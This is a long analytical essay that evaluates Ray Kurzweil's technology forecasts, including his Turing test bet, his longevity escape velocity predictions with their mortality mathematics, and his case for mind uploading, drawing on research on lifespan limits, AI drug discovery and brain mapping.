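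Splitting a prediction into parts gives credit for each part that came true, including parts that were easy to get right. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the nine volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. The volunteers split the predictions into more and smaller parts than Kurzweil did, which should, if anything, have raised his score.

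### "By 2010 computers will disappear"

Kurzweil predicted at the TED conference in February 2005 that computers would be small enough to be part of our clothing and surroundings. Images written directly onto the retina would provide full-immersion virtual reality, and people would interact with virtual personalities. The science journalist John Rennie used this example in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) to show why Kurzweil's predictions are so hard to score.

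Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear by 2010 was false if taken literally, since desktop computers were still common that year. A looser reading is that phones and other small devices would take over many of the jobs that only computers used to do. That was true in 2010, but it had already been true in 2005. The BlackBerry smartphone and the Treo, a rival, both came out in 2002, and Microsoft had sold pocket and tablet versions of Windows even earlier. Rennie noted that many people in the audience probably had such a device in their pockets during the talk. On this reading, the prediction adds only that these devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular.

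Kurzweil's October 2010 report defends a very similar passage from *The Singularity Is Near*. He points out that the passage refers to computers *arriving* at the beginning of the decade, and cites estimates that manufacturers shipped 3.8 billion embedded processors in 2009 and that a typical home contained at least 30 and a typical car another 30 or more. He says that when he wrote the passage in the early 2000s, computers were still bulky and people carried them under their arms. The BlackBerry was already on sale then, which weakens that last claim. The rest of the defence has some merit, because predicting that something rare will become common can be useful, and smartphones did spread very quickly after 2005. But the useful part of such a prediction is how common the thing will be, and he gave no figure.

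He divides the passage into ten predictions and marks seven correct, two essentially correct and one partially correct. One he marks "essentially correct" is that full-immersion virtual reality would be available at any time. His evidence was Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor that let people control video games by moving, and three-dimensional television, which he expected a new generation of games to build on. Neither brought such virtual reality into ordinary life. Nine of the ten predictions pass by his standards when counted separately. But someone planning for 2010 would have used the passage as a single description of daily life that year. Read that way, it fails even on his own marks, because three of its ten parts had not fully come true.

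### Where he did well and badly

Kurzweil did best with computers and networks. In 1990 he wrote that portable computers with wireless connections would give people access to international libraries and databases early in the next century. Rennie replies that this took little foresight, since in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on the Minitel network to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Minitel shows that the idea was not new, but it doesn't show that the prediction was easy. The newspaper report Rennie used for the Minitel figure also said that the same vision had "proved illusory" in the United States. Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

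He was good on data and privacy too. The 2019 panel gave its second-best mark to a prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, while databases somewhere recorded almost everything they did. For 1999 this is a striking forecast. (The best mark went to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist.)

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did worst. All 34 assessors agreed on only five of the 105 statements about 2019, and they marked them all false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike remote contact, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, or a simulated sense of touch that was widely available and fully convincing.

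Kurzweil's predictions about medicine also turned out badly. He expected life expectancy to exceed a hundred by 2019, and *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with the actual American figure of about 79. He limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies, but he expected medicine to speed up because he argued that it had become one once scientists could read the genome. Reading genomes did become exponentially cheaper, but a treatment must also work in a body, and lifespans did not improve at a similar rate.

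His predictions about how people would use technology were less accurate than those about what it could do. He expected software to do most of the teaching by 2009 while teachers attended to motivation and well-being. He also expected computing to keep the economy growing without interruption, but 2009 was the year of the worst recession in decades. Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, whose review The New Atlantis discusses, found most of the 2009 predictions wrong and gave the economic one as an example.

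Software is a partial exception, because some of his predictions about it were only too early. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use only in the late 2010s. He predicted that by 2019 most computing power would go to neural networks and "genetic algorithms", which improve programs through simulated evolution. He was wrong about genetic algorithms, but few specialists in 1999 would have predicted the rise of neural networks. According to *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, he also expected people to have automated personalities as companions by 2019. Chatbots of this kind became popular a few years later.

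### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is the subject of a bet he made with Kapor in 2002. It was the first on Long Bets, a website for long-term predictions that the Long Now Foundation runs. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set out the claim that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test". Kapor bet that the claim would prove true, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

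Turing said little about how to run his test, so Kurzweil and Kapor wrote detailed rules for their bet. According to *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem.

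Machines have passed much easier versions of the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the result, although he could have used it to claim that his prediction had come true early, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a fifteen-minute test would not be enough. He has judged this prediction much more strictly than his predictions for 2009.

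*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 was picked 36% of the time, so its result depended on acting as well as on general ability.

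The bet is much harder to win than this, because a judge with two hours can test memory, return to earlier answers and set problems that need sustained thought. A program can also fail by answering too quickly or showing more knowledge than a person would have. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

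### The standing of the 2029 date

As of December 2026, the best AI systems can converse for hours on almost any subject, write professional software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In some fields they already perform at the expert level Kurzweil required. They still can't do everything a person can, which was his standard in 2024, though the prediction has three years left. They make mistakes in visual tasks that people find easy, and robots can do only a small part of the manual work that people do.

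Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks far better than it did in 2010. Rennie reported then that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the date highly unrealistic and thought nobody had any idea how to build such a machine. Not every specialist agreed. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the most popular answers to when a computer would pass the Turing test were in 25 years and in 50 years. Today many specialists expect human-level AI around 2029 or sooner.

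Kurzweil deserves a lot of credit for choosing the date thirty years in advance and keeping it through two decades when a later one would have made him sound more reasonable. Recent progress also supports his faith in cheap computing, but not his expectation that the software would come from copying the brain. In 2010 he still thought scientists would fully simulate a human brain by about 2029.

Some of his defenders think he is right about what will happen but about ten years early. If so, his predictions for 2019 should be mostly true in 2029. If he instead expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be mostly true in 2039. The share that are true will probably rise either way, since technologies rarely disappear once invented. But if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as he predicted, neither theory fits, and adding ten years or doubling the wait would not correct all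 his dates.

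## The forecast that medicine will outrun ageing

Kurzweil also expects medicine to start outrunning ageing within a few years. At present, each year a person lives shortens their remaining life expectancy by nearly a year. He forecasts that medical progress will restore that year by about 2032 and more than a year afterwards, so that people's health improves as the years pass. This turning point is called longevity escape velocity. It would not make anyone immortal, because people would still die from accidents, violence and infections, as Gefen (2026) notes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. Kurzweil doesn't claim otherwise.

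He describes the route as a series of bridges, each of which should keep people alive long enough to cross the next. The first is to stay as healthy as possible with existing knowledge; at 61, he was taking 150 pills a day. The second is biotechnology. In TIME's *An Interview With Ray Kurzweil* (2010), he described therapies that would switch genes off or add new ones, and expected such technologies to become a million times more powerful in twenty years. The forecast for this stage now relies mainly on AI, which would generate millions of possible treatments for each problem and test them all on simulated patients.

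The third bridge is nanorobots small enough to travel in the blood. In Fortune's extract from the 2024 book, they monitor the blood and adjust its hormones, nutrients, oxygen and toxins, taking over much of the organs' work. The drugs of the 2020s would not cure ageing but would keep many people alive until the nanorobots arrived in the 2030s. Copying the mind into a computer would be a separate way to avoid death.

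### Kurzweil's dates for longer life

Kurzweil has kept his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity, but his date for outrunning ageing has moved. In January 2005, according to Coast to Coast AM's *Life Extension* (2005), he stood by his 1999 forecast for 2019 and expected lifespans of about 120 by 2029. That March, in The Kurzweil Library's *In Search of the Sixth Sense* (2005), he predicted that within about a decade there would be a mouse that doesn't age, and that human therapies based on it would follow within another decade.

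Kurzweil made his boldest forecast in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, a magazine profile (Kushner, 2009), which quotes him as expecting to be "biologically 40" in fifteen years, when he would be about 75. He thought the world would reach a "tipping point" at around the same time. The fifteen years ended in 2024, and Becker comments in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil, that the forecast doesn't seem to have worked out. Scientists have no agreed test of biological age, so nobody can check the claim exactly, but no treatment available in 2024 could have made a man in his seventies biologically 40 by any reasonable measure.

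In 2010 he put the "full flowering" of biotechnology 15 to 20 years away. By 2016 he was predicting escape velocity "around 2029", in remarks that GeekWire collected. He repeated 2029 at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, then moved the date to "around 2030" in the book he published a few months later and to roughly 2032 in his MIT lecture of October 2025. He gave 2032 again in 2026, in interviews covered by The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) in June and Зеркало.az's *Прогноз* (2026) in October.

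If the tipping point forecast in 2009 meant the same thing, the predicted date moved eight years later over sixteen years. It therefore got closer, unlike forecasts that always stay the same number of years away. But three of those eight years were added between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was advancing quickly.

The forecast dates for nanorobots changed even more. In 2009 Kushner reported that they were forecast for the 2030s, while ABC News' *Nanotech Could Make Humans Immortal by 2040, Futurist Says* (2009) said repair machines in the body were 30 or 40 years away. The 2016 remarks predicted that nanobots would begin helping the immune system by the 2020s.

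In recent versions of the forecast, Kurzweil also says that escape velocity will come first to people who are "most diligent" about their health. This makes the forecast hard to test, because a person who dies in 2033 may not have been diligent enough. Kurzweil would be 84 in 2032, and he is not the only forecaster who expects to live long enough to benefit.

### De Grey's argument and Google's company

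Kurzweil did not invent the idea of escape velocity, which the British ageing theorist Aubrey de Grey set out in *Escape Velocity* (2004), a review of a book on the economics of longer life. De Grey complained that the book's contributors, like most experts, considered only modest gains in lifespan. Many biologists were looking for drugs that would imitate the effects of eating less, which extends life in rodents, and hoped these would extend human life by perhaps 20%. De Grey proposed to repair the damage of ageing instead of slowing it down. He sorted the damage into seven categories, including lost cells, cells that fail to die, and waste that builds up inside and between cells, and listed a possible therapy for each.

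De Grey reasoned that if the first therapies added 30% to healthy life, the first people to receive them would gain about twenty years, during which scientists could develop better ones. He compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a slightly stronger one lifts the wearer away for good. He therefore thought the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five or ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports a similar claim in Kurzweil's latest book, that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

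De Grey was much more cautious than Kurzweil about when this would happen. He thought effective human therapies were probably at least 25 years away, which means 2029 at the earliest, and possibly a hundred. He was bolder about mice, and saw a high probability of success within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. His goal was to take mice of a long-lived strain that had already lived two thirds of their normal lifespan and treble the time they had left. A mouse that normally lives three years would be treated from age two and die at five. More than twenty years later, nobody has reported such mice. De Grey's forecast depended on money that the field did not get in that form, but Kurzweil's prediction of a mouse that doesn't age by about 2015 had no such condition and was wrong.

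In September 2013 Google founded Calico to study ageing and age-related diseases. Its chief executive was Arthur Levinson, who had led the biotechnology company Genentech, and *TIME* asked on its cover whether Google could solve death. Kurzweil had joined Google the year before, but Calico was a separate company and its work has been much more conventional than his forecasts. Its drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, missed its main goal in a trial that reported in January 2025. In 2018 Calico researchers analysed records of over 3,000 naked mole-rats, small African rodents that can live for more than thirty years, and found that their risk of dying did not rise with age.

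### The mathematics of escape velocity

The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that the death rate of human adults grows exponentially with age. In rich countries today, it doubles roughly every eight years of age. If *h*(*x*) is the yearly risk of dying at age *x*, then *h*(*x*) = *A* × 2<sup>*x*/8</sup>, where *A* is a constant. The risk therefore rises by about 9% with each year of age.

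To offset one year of ageing, medicine has to cut death rates at every age by 8.3% (a factor of 1.09) during that year. De Grey used 10%, which corresponds to a doubling time of about seven years. The cut must be repeated every year, because a single one only moves everyone back one year on the mortality curve, and from there they age as before. Even halving the death rate at every age would gain people only eight years.

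The table below follows a 60-year-old with a 1% risk of dying within the year, which is about average for an American of that age.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | The person's own risk | Median further years of life |
|---|---|---|
| none | doubles every 8 years | 22 |
| 1% | doubles every 9 years | 24 |
| 2% | doubles every 10 years | 26 |
| 4% | doubles every 15 years | 31 |
| 8.3% | stays at 1% | 69 |
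| 10% | halves every 37 years | more than half never die |

Most of the benefit comes only as progress nears the required speed. Progress at half that speed adds only about nine years, so a long period of good but insufficient progress would not come close to ending ageing. In the last row, the person's future risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, which leaves a chance of never dying. But death rates, including those from car crashes and murders, would have to keep falling by 10% a year forever, so nobody should take this row literally.

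At the threshold, everyone still dies eventually. A constant 1% risk of death each year gives an average of 1/0.01, or 100, more years. Half the people would die within 69 years, and about one in 150 would live another 500. When someone asked Kurzweil at South by Southwest whether anyone in the audience would live for 500 years, he answered, "Absolutely." For an even chance of living another 500 years, a person's risk would have to stay at about 0.14% a year, roughly that of an American in their early thirties, rather than at the level of a 60-year-old.

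### How fast death rates have fallen

Adjusted for age, the US death rate fell by about 1% a year between 1900 and 2019, one eighth as fast as escape velocity requires.

Life expectancy figures make the gap look smaller. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that American life expectancy at birth rose from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, a gain of about three months a year. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* (Hum, Verguet and colleagues, 2015) found that gains across 166 countries slowed from 5.9 to 4.0 months a year between 1950 and 2010. Someone might conclude from these figures that medicine already gives back a quarter or a third of each year, and so is partway to escape velocity.

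But much of the gain came from saving the young. *Top and bottom longevity of nations* traces ages at death in rich countries with long records. The age by which 10% of people had died was once near birth, but rose to about 60 or 70 after the middle of the twentieth century. The ages by which 90%, 95% and 99% had died rose only slightly, staying roughly between 80 and 100. Vaccines and clean water let far more people grow old but did little to change how they age. An American who reached 65 in 1950 could expect about 14 more years, and one who did so in 2019 just under 20. That is a gain of about one month per calendar year, compared with the twelve needed for escape velocity.

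A single good year would not show that anything had changed. The adjusted American death rate fell by about 9% in 2022, faster than the threshold, because the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic was over.

### Is there a limit to human lifespan?

Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, holds the record for the longest verified life. In 2016 the geneticists Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that her age was near a natural limit. They found that the age of the oldest person to die each year in France, Japan, Britain and the United States rose until about 1995 and then levelled off at around 115. They estimated that in any given year the chance of anyone living past 125 was less than 1 in 10,000.

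*Nature*, which had published the paper, printed five critical replies the next year. Critics objected that the team had looked at the data to choose where the trend seemed to change, then fitted a separate line to each side of that point. Each year's highest age at death also comes from a single person, so a few unusual lives can create or hide a plateau. Vijg said in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* that "flaws in our data were never found", but the main criticism was about the analysis.

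In 2018, Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues studied all 3,836 Italians who were 105 or older at some point between 2009 and 2015, rather than only record-holders, using carefully checked birth and death records. At these ages, the yearly risk of dying seemed to stop rising along the Gompertz curve and level off at about 50%, so they saw no sign of a maximum human lifespan. Some researchers suspect that small errors in recorded ages produce such plateaus, since a few people who are younger than recorded would lower the death rate.

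The two findings differ less than they seem to. If half of the survivors die each year, a 105-year-old has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of reaching 122. A constant risk of that size sets no maximum age, but very few people will live far past 115 unless the risk falls.

Neither study tested a treatment for ageing, because none existed. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, altered genes and the drug rapamycin all extend maximum lifespan in animals. He thinks human maximum lifespan hasn't increased because doctors treat individual diseases and not ageing itself. These results show that a species' usual maximum can change, but the largest effects are in short-lived animals such as worms. De Grey himself expected the benefit of eating less to be proportionally much smaller in people.

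The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published the most direct challenge to the optimists in 2024. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, along with Hong Kong and the United States. Improvement slowed in all of them except Hong Kong and South Korea. Even in Hong Kong, at 2019 death rates, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born that year would reach 100. They also calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising at its old pace, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150, a result Olshansky hoped readers would find ridiculous.

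Olshansky's team defined "radical life extension" as a gain in life expectancy of about three years per decade, while escape velocity requires ten. They called radical extension implausible unless new technologies address ageing itself. If they are right, extending the current trend cannot produce escape velocity either. Kurzweil, however, expects a new kind of medicine, which is the exception they made.

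Olshansky has earned some trust as a forecaster. In 1990, when many demographers expected steady gains to continue, he wrote that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to pass 85. Women's life expectancy has since passed 85 in several places, but for men and women combined, Hong Kong had only just reached that figure by 2019.

### Many causes and slow trials

Olshansky compares medicine in old age to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, with diseases as the moles, coming up faster and in greater numbers the longer a person lives. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If a perfect cure cut adult death rates by a fifth at every age, the Gompertz curve implies that people would gain only about two and a half years, because something else would soon kill most of those it saved. De Grey accepts this point, which is why he wanted to repair all seven kinds of damage.

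A treatment for ageing would also take years to test. Suppose a drug cuts death rates by 8.3%, the reduction that escape velocity requires every year, and researchers give it to 10,000 people aged 60 and a placebo to another 10,000. After five years, about 590 people in the placebo group will have died, and about 50 fewer in the drug group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in seven, so the researchers could not be sure that the drug worked. During those five years, escape velocity would have required four more drugs as effective as the first.

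Better computers speed up drug design much more than drug testing. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020 but did not show that it worked until November, even with the urgency of an emergency, ample funding and a disease that infects people within weeks. Most drugs spend six years or more in human trials, so a treatment meant to change death rates by 2032 should already be in trials.

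Kurzweil's answer is to test drugs on simulations instead of patients, and The News International quotes him as expecting trials on "simulated humans" by 2030. A simulation can save a lot of time where scientists understand the process well. But predicting what a drug does to a 60-year-old over twenty years requires a good model of ageing, and much of the evidence for that model would come from the long human studies the simulation is supposed to replace. Becker makes the same objection to Kurzweil's plan to develop brain implants on simulated brains, because nobody can build a simulated brain without first having better ways to look inside real ones.

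### Nanorobots in the blood

The idea for the nanorobots comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", molecular machines that would put atoms together mechanically, build copies of themselves, and eventually cure ageing. In a published debate with Drexler in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the way one wants. Drexler replied that computers, conveyors and positioning devices could control the reactions, but he did not produce a working design.

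Fraser Stoddart, who won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for building molecular machines, told Becker that shrinking cars and bicycles to the size of molecules "just makes no sense". At that scale, heat keeps everything shaking violently, and gears and robot arms do not behave as they do in a factory.

Kurzweil thinks Drexler won the debate. He reduces Smalley's case to the claim that something is impossible because it doesn't exist yet. That is unfair, because Smalley gave specific chemical reasons. But those reasons apply mainly to machines that can build almost anything, and a medical robot would not need that ability. Living cells also show that molecular machines can repair DNA and fight infection. Stoddart himself expects doctors to use artificial molecular machines one day, much as they now use replacement hips and heart valves.

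Existing devices are far from what Kurzweil described. In 2018 researchers folded DNA into tiny tubes that opened at tumours in mice and released a clotting enzyme to cut off the blood supply. In 2025 a team in Zurich used magnets outside the body to steer drug-carrying capsules through the blood vessels of pigs and sheep. The DNA tubes cannot steer and do only one chemical job, and the capsules are far larger than a cell. Reversing ageing would require machines that find their own way to trillions of cells, recognise many kinds of damage inside them, and repair it without causing more. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that nanotechnology would be able to make almost any physical product in the 2020s, but with three years of the decade left, nobody has built a molecular assembler.

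### AI in drug development and ageing research

The evidence for the second bridge is much better. Kurzweil told Science Friday that people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then did 200 million. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so AlphaFold's work is very useful to biologists, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Kurzweil overstates the result when he calls the shapes "exactly correct". They are predictions, and by the program's own confidence scores only about a third are highly accurate. Chemists also can't learn from a protein's shape alone whether blocking it will help a patient.

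The best-known trial of an AI-designed drug so far is of rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs, mostly in older people. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In the trial, published in 2025, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. This is a success for AI, but each group had fewer than twenty people, and early results often shrink in larger trials.

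*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted the trials of these drugs that had finished by the end of 2023. Of 24 drugs, 21 passed phase I, which mainly tests safety and usually stops a larger share. Four of ten passed phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is about the normal rate. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that AI has become good at designing molecules but is not yet much better than people at choosing which biological process to target.

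The most ambitious current approach to ageing is partial reprogramming, which briefly exposes cells to four proteins called the Yamanaka factors. Longer exposure can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one, but a shorter exposure may reverse some of the cell's ageing without changing its type. In 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences used a specialised AI model to redesign some of these proteins, and in laboratory dishes the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fifty-fold. Another start-up, NewLimit, has announced a prototype drug that restores lost functions in some human cells.

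In 2004 de Grey criticised the Harvard biologist David Sinclair for suggesting that medicine could extend life only modestly. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, planned the first human trial of partial reprogramming for 2026, in people with damaged optic nerves. The trial uses three of the four factors and omits the one most closely linked to cancer. A cell that goes back too far can form a tumour, and *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include the cancer cell biologist A. M. Shorrocks, gives this as one reason to doubt that reprogramming can slow ageing throughout the body without serious side effects. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and doctors can watch it closely, but success there would show that a damaged tissue can recover, not that people will live longer.

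The strongest recent result in mice came without the help of AI. In 2025, researchers in Cologne extended median lifespan by about 30% by combining rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug. That is a large effect, but the mice De Grey envisaged would have lived two thirds longer than normal and received no treatment until late in life.

Leaders of AI companies now make forecasts close to Kurzweil's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within a decade or so. Sam Altman of OpenAI put $180 million of his own money into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most detailed argument in a 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and thinks this could double the human lifespan to about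 150. All three have a commercial interest in optimism about AI, though Amodei and Hassabis trained as scientists in fields close to biology.

Amodei supports the figure of 150 by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so a second doubling would be "on trend". This is the weakest part of his argument, because the first doubling came largely from saving children and young adults, and those gains can't be repeated. He argues more persuasively that trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, and that AI could find drugs with much larger effects. If a drug halved the death rate of 60-year-olds, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would have about 50 deaths in the treated group in the first year and 100 in the other, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

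## The forecast that minds will be copied into computers

Ray Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father, Fredric, a composer from Vienna who died in 1970, when Ray was 22. He told Kushner that he keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He expects that after the Singularity, AI will use these records, Fredric's DNA and the memories of people who knew him to create someone who talks and behaves as Fredric did. In PBS NewsHour's *Ray Kurzweil on Bringing Back the Dead and a Viewer Question* (2012), the interviewer asked whether this would actually be his father. Kurzweil had told ABC News the year before that people could call it a replica, but that it would be more like his father than Fredric himself would be if he had lived.

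In 2016, Kurzweil began building a chatbot of his father, Fredric, nicknamed Fredbot. He digitised thousands of his father's documents, including lecture notes and love letters, and the chatbot answered questions with sentences Fredric had written (Michigan Public, 2023). In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that AI will first simulate the dead and eventually bring them back physically, according to ChannelNews' *Tech Expert Predicts Alarming Future Of AI*.

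Kurzweil forecasts that living people will be able to upload their minds, which means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. He expects nanorobots to be able to make such a copy in the early 2040s. Uploading would make the ageing of the body irrelevant, so it doesn't require medicine to advance faster than the body ages.

The Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 on the same assumption. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) described its aim as keeping a human brain alive in a robot and later, by 2045, uploading the mind to a computer. Itskov planned to move the first brain into a robot body by 2025, which did not happen. MIT Technology Review (2013) reported from his second congress that an android head he had ordered arrived late and stayed backstage, apparently because he found it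 unconvincing. Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the plan sounded optimistic but said the institute took such possibilities very seriously.

In 2018 the start-up Nectome offered to preserve customers' brains for a future generation to upload. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* explained that the embalming chemicals would have to enter the body while the customer was still alive. The method preserves fine structure very well, and Nectome's co-founder Robert McIntyre had won a prize for using it on a pig's brain. But Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, objected in *Time traveling refugees* that the company had no idea how anyone would turn a preserved brain back into a mind. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec,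 2018) reported that Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits by the time MIT's Media Lab ended a research contract with it. The founders then told Live Science that they had no plans to attempt an upload anytime soon.

All these plans rely on roughly the same argument:

1. A person is a pattern of information.
2. Someone can read that pattern from a brain.
3. A computer can run it.
4. The running program will be conscious.
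5. It will be the same person.

Someone can accept that a brain could be copied into a computer without accepting that the person would survive as the copy. A perfect working copy might feel nothing, or it might be conscious but wrongly believe that it is the person who was copied.

### Is a person a pattern?

Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every moment, but the pattern lasts for years. The body likewise replaces most of its molecules over time, so he concludes that a person is the pattern, not the matter.

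The turnover of molecules shows that nobody needs to keep the same atoms to survive, but not that keeping the same pattern is enough. A living body also persists while its molecules change, so the same facts are consistent with the view that a person is a living animal. A stream that keeps its shape is different from a second stream elsewhere with the same shape.

The philosopher Colin McGinn criticised Kurzweil's theory of how the mind works in "Homunculism", his March 2013 review of *How to Create a Mind* (2012) in *The New York Review of Books*. In the book, Kurzweil proposes that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers, each made of about 100 neurons. Low-level recognisers detect strokes, others combine strokes into letters, and others combine letters into words. McGinn thought pattern recognition might describe some kinds of perception but was a poor account of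 emotion, imagination or thinking about something absent. *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in *First Things*, made the related criticism that Kurzweil confuses concepts with mental images.

McGinn's title refers to the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining a mind by putting smaller minds inside it. Piippo (2013), in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*, quotes McGinn's complaint that even sober textbooks describe bits of the brain as if they "process information" and "receive messages". Neurons undergo electrical and chemical changes rather than receiving messages as people do. If a neuron really recognised a pattern, we would have to explain how, and if "recognised" is only a metaphor, Kurzweil hasn't explained recognition.

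One answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had argued since the 1970s that a mind can be explained by smaller minds inside it, as long as each is stupider than the whole. In his account, the parts at the bottom are so simple that a switch could do their job, so nothing remains to explain. A neuroscientist wrote to The New York Review of Books that McGinn's review was "devastating" but that McGinn had made a mistake or two himself. The success of artificial neural networks since 2013 also counts against part of the review, because layers of simple units have proved good at much more than perception, but it does not answer McGinn's point about consciousness.

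Supporters of uploading can also argue, without using the word "information", that a mind depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, and that other parts with the same effects would produce the same mind. This version avoids the homunculus fallacy, but uploading would still require finding out what all those effects are.

### Reading the pattern

To record a brain's structure, neuroscientists make a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. They preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

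| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far, at the level of single connections |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, first in 1986 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole female brain (2024); male brain and nerve cord (2026) |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 120,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with 16,000 neurons |

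The FlyWire project published its finished map of the female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons, in October 2024. A map of the male, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September 2026. The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, and human neurons are much larger and harder to trace. The human sample in the table is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

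The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly, though. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron but $86 billion at $1, a price per neuron that the one-page summary of the findings suggests the field could reach by about 2030. Most of the money goes to correcting errors. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust of $200–300 million to photograph a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion to check the tracing. AI already does much of that checking and will probably take over most of the rest, so it is reasonable to expect a complete map of a mouse brain within a decade or two.

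But a connectome is an incomplete description of a brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Most maps also omit the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, for 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring, because some chemical messages spread outside the connections. Scientists have had the worm's map for 40 years and still can't reproduce the animal's full behaviour from it.

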